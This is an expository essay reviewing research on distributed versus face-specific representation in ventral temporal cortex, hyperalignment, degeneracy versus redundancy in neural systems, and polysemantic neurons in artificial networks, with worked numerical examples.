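Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues proposed in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001) that no region is dedicated to recognising faces. On their account, each kind of object produces its own pattern of strong and weak responses across a wide stretch of ventral temporal cortex, the underside of the temporal lobe, which includes the fusiform gyrus. The weak responses are as much a part of the representation as the strong ones, and on this view the fusiform face area is just where the pattern for faces peaks.

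They compare this to colour vision. Some neurons signal where a colour lies between red and green, and others where it lies between yellow and blue. A colour that drives the red-green neurons as hard as possible towards red can still look slightly orange or slightly violet, depending on the small response of the yellow-blue neurons. Someone who recorded only the largest response would miss the difference.

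To test the idea, Haxby and colleagues scanned six people as they looked at eight categories of picture: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled nonsense images. Each person completed twelve scanning runs, each with one 24-second block per category. The participants had to notice when the same face or object appeared again from a different angle. The researchers then kept only the voxels in ventral temporal cortex whose response differed significantly between categories.

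The analysis, which became a standard form of pattern analysis, has four steps:

1. Split each person's data into even-numbered and odd-numbered runs, and measure every voxel's response to every category in each half.
2. In each half, subtract the voxel's average response across all categories, so that what remains shows whether it responds more or less than usual to each one.
3. Correlate the pattern for a category in one half with the pattern for the same category in the other half, and with the pattern for a different category in the other half.
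4. Count the comparison as correct if the same-category correlation is higher.

This invented example shows the arithmetic for three categories and six voxels, with the second step already done. A positive number means that a voxel responded more than its own average.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Voxel 5 | Voxel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, even runs | 6 | -2 | 1 | -3 | 0 | -2 |
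| Shoes, even runs | -3 | 4 | -3 | 1 | -2 | 0 |
| Chairs, even runs | -3 | -2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Faces, odd runs | 5 | -3 | 0 | -2 | 1 | -3 |
| Shoes, odd runs | -2 | 4 | -2 | 0 | -3 | 1 |
| Chairs, odd runs | -3 | -1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A correlation of 1 means two patterns rise and fall together exactly, and -1 means one rises wherever the other falls. Across all six voxels, faces correlate with faces at 0.95 and shoes with shoes at 0.93. Faces on even runs correlate with shoes on odd runs at -0.57, and shoes on even runs with faces on odd runs at -0.76. Each pair of categories gives four comparisons between a same-category and a cross-category correlation, and here the same-category correlation is higher in all four.

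This success might depend entirely on voxel 1, which responds most to faces, and voxel 2, which responds most to shoes. We can test this by removing both. The remaining four voxels all respond most to chairs. Their values for faces on even runs are 1, -3, 0 and -2, which average -1, so the deviations from that average are 2, -2, 1 and -1. On odd runs, the deviations for faces are 1, -1, 2 and -2. Multiplying the two sets pairwise and adding gives 8, and dividing by 10 (the square root of the product of the two sums of squares) gives a correlation of 0.8. The deviations for shoes on odd runs are -1, 1, -2 and 2, so their correlation with faces on even runs is -0.8. The patterns still separate faces from shoes because voxels 3 and 5 respond a little more to faces than to shoes, and voxels 4 and 6 do the reverse.

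Haxby and colleagues found the same in real brains. Using all the category-sensitive voxels, they identified the category from the response pattern in 96% of pairwise comparisons, with no errors for faces, houses or scrambled pictures. When the right category had to beat all seven others at once, accuracy was 83%, against 12.5% by chance. They then removed every voxel that responded most to either of the two categories in a comparison, in either half of the data, and pairwise accuracy fell only to 94%. Blurring in the scanner could have spread a strong response into neighbouring voxels, so they also removed the neighbours of the excluded voxels. This brought the share removed to 58% on average, and accuracy was still 92%.

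The study's best-remembered test is the reverse one, which used only the voxels that responded most to a single category. Within the face tissue, about 3 of the 23 cubic centimetres analysed, the pattern of response identified the correct category in 83% of comparisons. The study concluded that the fusiform face area is not dedicated to faces but is part of a larger representation of all objects.

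That 83% is less impressive than it looks because it includes easy comparisons, in which one picture was a face, a house or a scrambled image. A better test of whether the face tissue represents objects in general is whether its responses distinguish cats, bottles, scissors, shoes and chairs from one another. Accuracy for these five categories ranged from 70% to 81%, each figure averaged over comparisons with all seven other categories, and the figure for shoes was not reliably better than chance. If the comparisons with faces, houses and scrambled pictures were all correct, the remaining ones would average about 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The true figure could be much higher, since 58% is the lowest that the published averages allow, but those averages aren't enough to calculate it.

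### Information that is there and information that is used

The dispute conflates three questions: what information the tissue contains, whether the rest of the brain uses that information, and what the tissue is for. The correlation method addresses the first. It shows that a scientist can tell from scans of face tissue whether a person is looking at shoes or chairs, but no part of the brain has to perform the same calculation.

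Spiridon and Kanwisher replied in 2002 with a variant of the method, which Cowell and Cottrell describe in detail in *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces?*. The same photographs had appeared in both halves of the original data, so the patterns might have reflected the pictures' brightness or outlines rather than their category. Haxby and colleagues had addressed this by showing that patterns for photographs could identify line drawings of the same category. Spiridon and Kanwisher instead split the data so that the two halves contained different views of the same objects, or different objects altogether, and accuracy hardly changed. They also confirmed that category information remained after they removed the face-selective or house-selective voxels.

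Spiridon and Kanwisher then tested whether the voxels most selective for a category carry better information about it. For each category, they took the 30 most selective voxels, wherever those lay. To avoid the problem with easy comparisons, they left out comparisons with the selected category when measuring how well the voxels distinguished everything else. The 30 face voxels were better at distinguishing faces from other things than at distinguishing the other things from each other. No other set had this advantage for its own category, including the 30 shoe voxels. Spiridon and Kanwisher took this as evidence that the brain has specialised machinery for faces but not for shoes.

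Cowell and Cottrell tested that inference on an artificial system with no such machinery. They passed photographs from Haxby's experiment through filters that pick out edges, as early visual cortex does, and reduced the result to 20 numbers per picture. They fed these numbers into a Kohonen network, a flat grid of units that learns without being told what the pictures show. For each picture, the most active unit adjusts its connections to match the picture more closely, its neighbours adjust theirs a little less, and distant units do not change. Units close together therefore come to respond to similar pictures. Most of the 100 networks they trained developed patches of units for faces, houses and other categories.

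Cowell and Cottrell repeated both sets of analyses, treating the units as voxels. Like Haxby and colleagues, they could remove the units most active for the two categories being compared without reducing accuracy, which stayed at 85%. But they also reproduced Spiridon and Kanwisher's result. The 30 most face-selective units scored 85% on faces and between 69% and 81% on the other categories, whereas the 30 most chair-selective units scored 77% on chairs and 85% on houses. A plausible reason is that photographs of faces closely resemble each other and look unlike anything else in the set, which any system that groups similar pictures would pick up.

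The network's percentages can't be compared with those from brains. The network has almost no noise, so the usual scoring gave 100% every time, and Cowell and Cottrell replaced it with a graded score that they tuned to avoid this. The pattern of results still means that the advantage for faces can't count as evidence for a special mechanism, though the model doesn't show that brains lack one. The model's grid does have a face patch, which developed from the similarity of the pictures alone.

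A study supporting Haxby's distributed account has a similar weakness. Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004), in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, trained a small neural network to identify an object's category from voxel activity. It was right 83% of the time on new data, and largely the same voxels contributed to every category. But the classifier could use any voxel that improved its predictions, and the rest of the brain may not rely on the same ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Grootswagers and colleagues could decode a picture's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the picture.

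### Face patches in monkeys

A voxel contains several million neurons, so no pattern of voxels can reveal whether the face area consists of cells that all respond a little to everything, or of face cells with other cells scattered among them. Doris Tsao and colleagues settled this for one part of the macaque brain. They had used fMRI to find several small face patches in the temporal lobe, and in 2006 they reported recordings from single cells in one of these patches in two monkeys. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97% responded strongly to faces compared with other objects.

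Such strong selectivity is hard to reconcile with the idea that a face region is just the peak of a general pattern, at least if the human face area resembles the monkey's. But it doesn't contradict Haxby's measurements. A cell that fires 50 times a second for faces might fire four times for shoes and six times for bottles, and averaged over thousands of cells, that small difference is enough to tell shoes from bottles. The same tissue can therefore be strongly selective for faces and still carry information about other categories, though the brain may or may not use those weaker responses.

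### Stimulating face areas

The most direct way to find out whether the brain uses the activity in a region is to change that activity. Brain damage is less informative than one might expect. It leaves some patients unable to recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. Haxby and colleagues acknowledged in 2001 that their account did not make clear how a lesion could have such a selective effect, but argued that the lesions tend to be large and that nobody had shown the small face-responsive region to be the critical part.

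Electrical stimulation is more precise. Allison and colleagues found that stimulating the sites where faces evoked their characteristic voltage frequently left patients temporarily unable to name familiar faces. But naming a face requires more than seeing it, so the failure could have arisen at a later stage. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues described a patient who could report what he saw while they stimulated two face-selective sites, about a centimetre apart, in his right fusiform gyrus. The faces of people in the room appeared to change shape, while objects without faces looked the same. Faces also looked the same when the researchers stimulated nearby sites that were not face-selective, or only pretended to stimulate. Unlike the earlier patients, he could still name famous people from pictures without a significant deficit, so the stimulation had changed how faces looked to him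 rather than his ability to name them.

A 2017 experiment by Gerwin Schalk and colleagues addresses the weak responses to other objects more directly. When they stimulated a patient's fusiform face area while he looked at various objects, he saw an illusory face superimposed on whatever he was looking at, but the object itself looked unchanged. If the region's activity also helped to represent the object, disturbing it should have altered the object's appearance. The evidence comes from only one patient, but it suggests that the rest of the brain interprets activity in this tissue as a face, even if a pattern analysis can extract information about other objects from it.

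The conclusion needs some caution, because stimulation adds a large artificial signal without removing the natural one. It can show that a strong signal affects perception, but not whether the brain also uses weaker ones. Experiments on monkeys also show a less clear boundary between faces and other objects. Sebastian Moeller, Tsao and colleagues reported in 2017 that stimulating a macaque's face patches strongly disrupted its judgements of faces and had no effect on its judgements of many objects. But it did affect judgements of some other objects, including apples, whose round shape is compatible with a face, and simplified drawings of houses. It even affected judgements of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch. These last cases suggest that the current's effects spread to other tissue, so stimulating a patch can't be a pure test of what that patch contributes.

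### What a face cell measures

Tsao's first recordings compared faces with a modest number of other objects. Using enough objects makes it possible to investigate why a face cell responds to faces. The cell might detect features specific to faces, such as eyes above a mouth, or it might respond to a general visual property that faces have to an unusual degree.

Pinglei Bao, Tsao and colleagues proposed a distributed account in 2020. They fed many pictures of objects through an artificial network trained to classify images, and looked for the dimensions along which its responses varied most. The top two ran from animate to inanimate and from stubby to spiky. When they recorded from the macaque's temporal lobe, single cells behaved as if each measured an object's position along some direction in this space, and cells with similar directions sat together. The two dimensions divide the space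 into four quadrants, and each quadrant had its own network of patches in the cortex. The face patches made up the network for animate, stubby objects, while bodies, which are animate and spiky, had another.

On this account, the face area is specialised, but it is one part of a map that covers all objects, much as an area for upright lines might be part of a map of orientations. Each cell performs a single operation, measuring position along one direction, and recognising faces is the most noticeable use of that measurement.

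In 2023, Kasper Vinken, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues tested a similar idea by recording from cells in and around macaque face patches as the animals viewed hundreds of objects that were not faces. A cell's responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. This would not be expected if the cells detected facial features, since the objects had none. Colour and simple shape could not explain the prediction, but features learned by a network trained on objects in general could. Features learned by a network trained only to tell faces apart did less well. Vinken and colleagues argue that researchers have misunderstood these cells by testing them mostly with faces.

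If this is right, the weak responses that Haxby and colleagues emphasised are the low end of the same scale on which faces score highly, rather than noise or a separate code for shoes. This would also help to explain why these experiments repeatedly find responses to apples, and it might explain the responses to cars, birds and Greebles if those objects share the relevant properties. Artificial networks that learn to recognise both faces and objects tend to process the two separately, so a division of labour can develop from general-purpose learning.

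A later study by Yuelin Shi, Tsao and colleagues (2023) reported that face cells use a code that applies to all objects only briefly after a picture appears. The whole population then switches code within about 20 milliseconds, but only if the picture is a face. The direction each cell measures changes, and the cells begin to respond to finer differences between faces. The early response would let the patch detect a face, and the later one would identify whose it is. This looks more like a dedicated function than anything in recordings averaged over the whole response, and it suggests that Vinken's general features may best describe the detection stage. A single description such as "measures how stubby and animate a thing is" would then fail to predict what the cells do a tenth of a second later, so the case that they work in one fixed way is weaker than the object map alone would imply.

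### The same information in different maps

In 2001, Haxby and his colleagues had to analyse each person separately because no available method could line up the fine detail of two brains. Strong responses to faces or houses fall in roughly the same place in most people, but the voxel-by-voxel pattern within those places differs from person to person. Extending the distributed view, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hyperalignment* that this fine detail carries the same information in every brain, arranged differently in each.

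Their method aligns people's brains by their response patterns instead of matching voxels by anatomical position. It treats the response to each picture, or to each moment of a film that everyone watches, as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. The more differently the tissue responds to two pictures, the farther apart their points lie. The method then rotates each person's space to align the points for the same picture or film moment across people.

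Take two people and two voxels each, with responses again measured from each voxel's average.

| | Faces | Houses | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, voxels 1 and 2 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Person B, voxels 1 and 2 | 3, 4 | -4, 3 | -1, 7 |

The distances between categories are the same in A and B, with faces and houses about 7.1 apart and cats exactly 5 from each. The individual voxels differ, since A's voxel 1 responds to faces and not to houses, and neither of B's voxels does quite that. Combining B's voxels into two new quantities, 0.6 × voxel 1 + 0.8 × voxel 2 and -0.8 × voxel 1 + 0.6 × voxel 2, gives 5 and 0 for faces and 0 and 5 for houses, the same as in A. A researcher could have worked out these weights from faces and houses alone, and they would have correctly predicted A's response to cats, which is 5 and 5.

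In real data, person *i*'s responses form a table Bᵢ, with a row for each picture or moment and a column for each voxel, and Rᵢ is that person's rotation. The method chooses the rotations that minimise the sum over all people of ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖, where M is the average of all the rotated tables. In practice it aligns one person's table with another's, averages them, aligns the next person's with that average, and repeats. The whole-cortex version starts from an ordinary anatomical alignment and combines only voxels that lie near each other, so that it doesn't mix distant parts of the brain.

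A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it can't create agreement between people whose tissue distinguishes the pictures differently. Methods that mostly preserve the distances also tend to predict new data better than methods that don't, although Haxby and colleagues report that relaxing the constraint slightly helps. Both facts support the claim that the shared information is real. They conclude from this that brains share information content, and that the response profile of any particular spot is "mutable and secondary". They add that the borders of areas may matter less than people thought, though their model can reproduce those borders in an individual by combining its components.

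The second conclusion goes beyond what the method can show. Hyperalignment defines information as the distances between patterns, which survive any rotation, so it would treat the position of a response as secondary whether or not position mattered to the brain. Position does matter when tissue is damaged. Suppose a small stroke destroys voxel 1 in both of the people above, whose brains held the same information beforehand. Person A has only voxel 2 left, which responds identically to houses and cats, so the two can no longer be distinguished. Person B's voxel 2 still distinguishes all three categories, with responses of 4 for faces, 3 for houses and 7 for cats.

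## How does degeneracy in the brain differ from redundancy?

In the stroke example, person B could still tell faces, houses and cats apart after losing a voxel. This is degeneracy rather than redundancy because the surviving voxel was not a copy of the lost one. Redundant parts behave alike in every situation, while degenerate parts give the same result in some situations and different results in others.

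In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that it occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations, and that it is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it.

The genetic code is the simplest case of degeneracy. Cells build proteins from 20 amino acids and read the instructions in codons, which are groups of three letters from a four-letter alphabet. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, so most amino acids have several. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) gives the example of serine. UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all code for it, so changing the last letter of any of them still produces serine. But these codons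 are not duplicates, because other mutations affect them differently. If the middle letter of UCU changes to A, the cell inserts tyrosine instead. The same change in UCA produces a stop signal, which cuts the protein short.

### The formulas, worked out with lamps

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, proposed a way to put numbers on both properties. Their measures use mutual information, which is how much the state of some parts reveals about the output, counted in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a set of parts A and an output O, it is

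I(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a state before anyone looks at it. A part can carry information about the output without influencing it, for instance if something else drives both. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into the parts of A and measure how much of it shows up in O.

Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, set out both formulas. For a system X with n parts x₁ to xₙ, they are

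redundancy = Σᵢ I(xᵢ; O) − I(X; O)

degeneracy = ½ Σₖ ⟨ I(Sₖ; O) + I(X − Sₖ; O) − I(X; O) ⟩

Redundancy adds up what each part conveys alone and subtracts what the whole system conveys. To calculate degeneracy, we cut the system into a set Sₖ of k parts and the remainder, X − Sₖ, and ask how much more the two sides convey separately than the whole does. The angle brackets average this over every possible choice of k parts, and the sum runs over all values of k from 1 to n. The half is there because every cut comes up twice. (The printed version in Albert and colleagues adds up the choices, but their text describes an average.)

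Three wall switches can illustrate the formulas. Each switch flips one or more lamps when pressed, like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase. To measure how much information a set of switches conveys about the lamps, we set each switch in the set by a coin toss and leave the others alone. If one switch is wired to one lamp, the switch and the lamp each have an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is also 1 bit, because the switch determines the lamp's state. Their mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

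| Wiring | One switch | Two switches | All three | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch has its own lamp | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| All three switches flip the same lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |
| One flips lamp A, one flips lamp B, one flips both | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |

Three switches can only be divided into one switch and a pair, so degeneracy is the first column plus the second minus the third. Redundancy is three times the first column minus the third.

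When each switch has its own lamp, both scores are zero, and losing any switch loses a lamp. When all three switches flip the same lamp, they are exact copies and redundancy is at its highest. Degeneracy is half the redundancy, as it is for any number of exact copies. In the last system, no two switches do the same thing, yet any two can produce every combination of the lamps, so any one can break without loss. Degeneracy is supposed to describe systems like this, but this one's score of 1 is no higher than that of the copies.

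The redundancy and degeneracy scores diverge in larger systems. If eight switches all flip one lamp, redundancy is 7 and degeneracy is 3.5. If the eight are spread over four lamps, two to a lamp, redundancy falls to 4 and degeneracy rises to 6. Each further copy of the same part raises degeneracy by only half a bit, so a system can score higher if its spare parts back up several outputs instead of one. In simulations, Tononi and colleagues likewise found that degeneracy was low either when a system's parts acted independently or when they all did much the same thing. It was high when parts could affect the output in similar ways and also have independent effects. *Degeneracy*, a review of the idea across biology, describes degenerate components as both functionally redundant and functionally independent.

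However, in the system with four lamps, every switch still has an exact duplicate. The formula measures only what the parts convey, so it omits the requirement that they be structurally different. A high score shows that the system backs up many different outputs, but not that the backups are built differently.

Measured redundancy also depends on whether we inject noise or only record the system's activity. For example, two staircase switches can control one lamp. If we set one switch at a time by coin toss, each conveys 1 bit about the lamp and so do both together, which gives a redundancy of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If we only record people using both switches at random, each switch's position alone gives 0 bits about the lamp and both positions together give 1 bit, so the same formula gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) object to measures of this form because they mix redundancy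 with synergy, which is information available only from several parts together. A recorded system with one bit of each would score zero.

Real networks are also too big for the degeneracy formula. Albert and colleagues calculate that a network of 100 parts can be split in two in more than 10³⁰ ways. They add that the redundancy measure gives a single number, which doesn't show which parts are redundant. *Shannon invariants* (2025) avoids the size problem by calculating averages over the whole system, such as how widely its information can be accessed through more than one variable, without working out every piece.

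### Same rhythm, different settings

Karl Friston and Cathy Price argued in 2003 for distinguishing degeneracy from redundancy in the anatomy of cognition. *A Computational Neural Model for Mapping Degenerate Neural Architectures* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites them, among others, for the view that the two differ in flexibility. Both kinds of system can reach an output in several ways, but a degenerate one has more freedom to choose between them. Choosing between exact duplicates makes no difference, whereas one of two different routes may suit the circumstances better. Sajid, Parr and colleagues extended the distinction, treating redundancy as something for the brain to limit and degeneracy as something worth maintaining.

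In a small circuit in the stomach nervous system of crabs and lobsters, a group of pacemaker neurons drives two kinds of follower neurons, and together they fire in a regular sequence called the pyloric rhythm. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of its synapses and the properties of its neurons. Very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, reproduces two of these models, whose voltage traces look nearly the same although their synapses and ion channels (the pores that carry current through a neuron's membrane) differ widely.

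Bernard uses degeneracy to explain why animal experiments can mislead. Suppose a researcher blocks one potassium current in many animals to test whether it shapes a circuit's rhythm. The drug may weaken the rhythm in some animals and do nothing in others whose circuits barely use that current. The average would be a moderate weakening, which describes neither group. Bernard compares this to a machine that computes the square root of 4 and returns sometimes about 2 and sometimes about −2, averaging 0.

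Circuits that produce the same rhythm may still respond differently to change. Haddad and Marder found in 2018, according to Bernard, that the rhythm stays stable as the temperature rises in some animals but not in others. If the circuits were exact duplicates, they would all fail at the same temperature.

This is degeneracy between individuals. Ozkirli and colleagues distinguish it from degeneracy within an individual, where one brain has more than one way to produce a behaviour. Prinz and colleagues' result is close to the machine-learning sense of degeneracy, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. It doesn't protect any particular crab, because a crab whose rhythm depends on the potassium current isn't helped by another crab's ability to do without that current. Bernard suggests that a circuit which loses a type of channel could reconfigure itself to resemble the other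 model. The simulations show that a suitable configuration exists, but not that an animal can reach it.

### What a lesion can miss

Within one brain, degeneracy affects what researchers can learn from damage, as Price and Friston argued in 2002. Seghier and Price (2018) give a simple version of the argument in *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*. Suppose two different sets of regions, X and Y, can each perform a task. If a stroke damages only one set, the patient uses the other, so only damage to both causes a deficit.

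Suppose that among 100 stroke patients, 20 have damage to X and 20 have damage to Y. If the two are unrelated, about 4 patients have both, and only these 4 fail the task. Sixteen of the 20 patients with damage to X perform normally, so a researcher could easily decide that X has nothing to do with the task. She might also attribute the 4 failures to the size of the stroke, since a stroke that damages both X and Y is likely to be large. Seghier and Price conclude that the combination of damaged areas explains the effects of brain damage better than lesion volume or damage to any one area.

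The same example shows why a function may have no single region that is both necessary and sufficient for it. Suppose the task is to read a word aloud, and both routes also need region Z, which controls the mouth. Z is necessary but not sufficient, and X alone is neither. X and Z together are sufficient but not necessary, because Y and Z would also work. The task still depends on specific regions, Z and either X or Y, whereas under Lashley's equipotentiality only the amount of damage matters.

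Ay and Krakauer (2006) define separate formal measures of how much a node contributes to a network's function and how much the network changes after it loses the node and reconfigures itself. A brain region can score high on contribution and low on change if other regions take over its function, as backup heads do in transformers.

### Reading aloud and planning a movement

Seghier and Price's main example is reading. A skilled reader can say a familiar word aloud either by turning its spelling into sounds or by recognising the whole word. How much a person uses each route depends on teaching ("sound it out" or "look and say"), practice and aptitude. Seghier and Price report that scans have distinguished different pathways for reading very familiar object names. In patients, damage to two pathways affected reading more than damage to one, as expected if either pathway can support reading.

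The two routes overlap only partly. Both can read "cat", but sounding out gives the wrong pronunciation for "yacht", and whole-word recognition fails on made-up words such as "blick". A patient who has lost one route may therefore seem unimpaired on a list of common, regularly spelled words but fail on a different list, whereas no list would reveal the loss of one of two true duplicates.

The mouse motor cortex is closer to redundancy. When Li and colleagues (2016) silenced one hemisphere's motor area, preparatory activity recovered during the delay, but it did not recover when they silenced both. Hu and colleagues list three arrangements the experiment had to distinguish: each hemisphere might sustain its own activity independently, both might hold the plan redundantly, or each might depend on the other. If the hemispheres were independent, the silenced side could not have recovered its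 plan, and if they depended on each other, silencing one should have disrupted both. Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, and each side could still maintain preparatory activity.

Hu and colleagues describe the result as "selectively coupled and partially redundant modules". The two areas are mirror images and hold information about the same upcoming movement, so they are much more alike than the two reading routes. They still may not be exact duplicates, because the experiment tested one kind of movement plan over a short delay, and the areas could differ in other tasks.

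### How redundancy could make a reused region look dedicated

Critics of neural reuse cite patients who lose one ability and keep the others as evidence that the brain has dedicated regions. Anderson questioned how selective many of these losses were. John Zerilli accepts that the losses are selective, but argues in *Neural Redundancy and Its Relation to Neural Reuse* (2022) that neural redundancy explains them better than the traditional modular account does.

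The toy system shows how this could work. Its copying head served both the owner task and the city task, so removing it broke both. Suppose the system instead had two identical copying heads, one connected to the owner task and the other to the city task. Removing the first would break only the owner task, and an experimenter would conclude that she had found an owner head. But the two heads do the same computation and neither is specialised for owners, so the removal reveals only how they are connected.

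This explanation requires the copies to be connected separately. If both copies served both tasks, removing one would break neither, and there would be no dissociation to explain. A critic could also say that, for the patient, a copy that serves only one task is a dedicated part. The disagreement is then about whether to classify parts by how they work or by what they are used for. This matters in practice because, if the copies work the same way, reconnecting the surviving one could restore the lost ability without building anything new. Recovery by this route would be evidence for Zerilli's account.

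### Four patterns of activity, one level of performance

*Multiple brain activation patterns underlying successful visual short-term memory* (Jansen, Salami and colleagues, 2026) looked for degeneracy in scans of 113 healthy adults aged 23 to 87. On each trial, participants saw three displays of coloured dots. In one, two or all three displays, the dots moved in a single direction, which participants had to remember. After a blank eight-second interval, they turned a pointer to show which way the dots of one colour had moved. With three directions to remember, participants retained 2.4 on average.

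The researchers compared brain activity during the blank interval when people were remembering three directions and when they were remembering one. They grouped 418 small regions into seven modules according to which regions varied together from person to person. Latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding types of people in a data set, then produced four subgroups. The subgroups differed mainly in how they used the modules for frontal control, vision, attention to the outside world and the "default mode" (regions usually more active at rest). They did not differ in age, sex, education or performance.

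This is what degeneracy between people would look like, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers excluded eight people who performed very badly, which makes the remaining participants more alike. The four subgroups, drawn from 113 people, are also small, so modest differences in performance could go undetected. And latent profile analysis can divide people into types even if they vary along a continuum. However, the subgroups also differed in their white matter, mostly in a tract connecting the frontal and temporal lobes. Because the white-matter scans came from a separate session, this difference makes it less likely that the subgroups are just an artefact of the method.

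An ordinary group analysis would have missed the subgroups. Khan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating data in which different trials of the same task activated different sets of regions, then applying the standard analysis. With enough data, this analysis can still find significant activity, but the resulting map misdescribes the individual trials. Hyperalignment wouldn't solve this, because it looks for a shared set of distances between responses, and people who do a task in different ways may not have one.

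### Different parts or different strategies

In the short-term memory study, the relation between brain activity and performance also varied between subgroups, especially in the frontal control module. Jansen and colleagues suggest that people may have used different cognitive operations. If so, the four groups got similar scores by using different operations, rather than by performing the same operations with different parts of the brain.

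The main objection to claims of degeneracy in cognition is that people who seem to do the same task with different brain regions may be doing different tasks. Seghier and Price describe a task in which someone in a scanner sees the number 8 and has to say the sum of all the numbers from 1 to 8. One person adds them one at a time, while another multiplies 8 by 9 and halves the result. Both answer 36, but one relies on repeated addition and the other on a remembered formula, so their brains unsurprisingly show different activity. A researcher who knew this would describe two tasks, each perhaps with its own fixed set of regions. Critics expect that a fine enough analysis would split every other apparent case of degeneracy in the same way.

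Part of the reply is that Edelman and Gally's definition includes parts that yield the same output, whether or not they perform the same operation. The two reading routes work differently but serve the same use. Describing them more finely does not weaken the practical consequences. A patient who can no longer sound out words can still read "cat", and a lesion study of reading can still miss the route she lost.

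Some cases of degeneracy remain under the finer description. The two crab circuits produce the same voltage traces, so nobody can say they use different strategies. Language depends on the right hemisphere rather than the left in about 7% of people, and Seghier and Price attribute this mostly to genes. They call such variation intrinsic, unlike strategic variation, which comes from having learned to do a task one way or another. But intrinsic factors probably explain less than 30% of the differences in brain activity between people, so the critic may be right about many of the cases reported from brain scans.

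If the critic insists that any difference in structure must reflect a difference in function, degeneracy is impossible by definition, and no experiment could count for or against it. If the critic instead asks researchers to say which function they mean, the objection is more useful and can be tested. Experimenters can instruct people to use one strategy and see whether their brain activity converges. Seghier and Price also predict how patients recover from brain damage. Patients should compensate quickly if healthy people can switch easily between two systems, and more slowly if they first have to practise the one they don't usually use. Where there is no sign that anyone can use more than one system, the differences between people may be intrinsic, and recovery should be slowest.

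## What has been found about network neurons that respond to unrelated things?

Reuse and degeneracy both involve parts whose functions we can describe, but many neurons in artificial networks seem to resist description. Researchers first noticed this in networks that classify images. They usually studied a neuron by running many pictures through the network and looking at the ones that activated it most. In 2016, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune pointed out that these pictures can fall into separate groups. Their unit for the category "grocery store" responded to both shop fronts and rows of produce, which are two views of one concept. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a harder case in the image classifier InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared some subtle property, they also generated images that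 activated the neuron strongly. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts, with no obvious common element.

One of InceptionV1's neurons combines windows, car bodies and wheels into a clean detector for cars. Although the network has learned to detect cars, in the next layer it spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

Language models have such neurons too. In a one-layer transformer, Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Estimates of how common such neurons are depend on who or what judges them. Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported that people could find a clear interpretation for about 35% of the MLP neurons they examined in an ordinary transformer. An activation function designed to discourage neurons from mixing features raised this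 to 60%, though the group suspected that it did so partly by hiding other features more deeply.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A low score could mean that the neuron responds to unrelated things or that GPT-4 explained it badly. The same year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied seven language models and found that early layers represented many features through combinations of polysemantic neurons, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single property of the context, such as whether the text was in French.

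### Top-activating examples

Much of this work starts from the inputs that activate a neuron most. Even when these inputs have something in common, that is weak evidence that the neuron represents it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by giving BERT, a transformer that produces representations of sentences, about 625,000 sentences from four sources. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed by source. Those from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

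Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, others contained the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of BERT's 768 output numbers), and the rest contained sentences drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons (80%), 27 of the 33 random directions (82%) and 4 of the 29 random draws (14%). So the top sentences for neurons were no more coherent than those for random directions.

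BERT places similar sentences near each other, and the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they tend to resemble each other. Each data set also occupies its own part of the space, so the furthest sentences change with the source. A stricter test is whether a word becomes steadily more or less common as the activation rises. This was true of 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only about 6% showed the same trend in both. We would expect about 3% if the trends in the two sources were unrelated. Some directions therefore keep their meaning across sources, but most of the trends found in one source don't carry over to the other.

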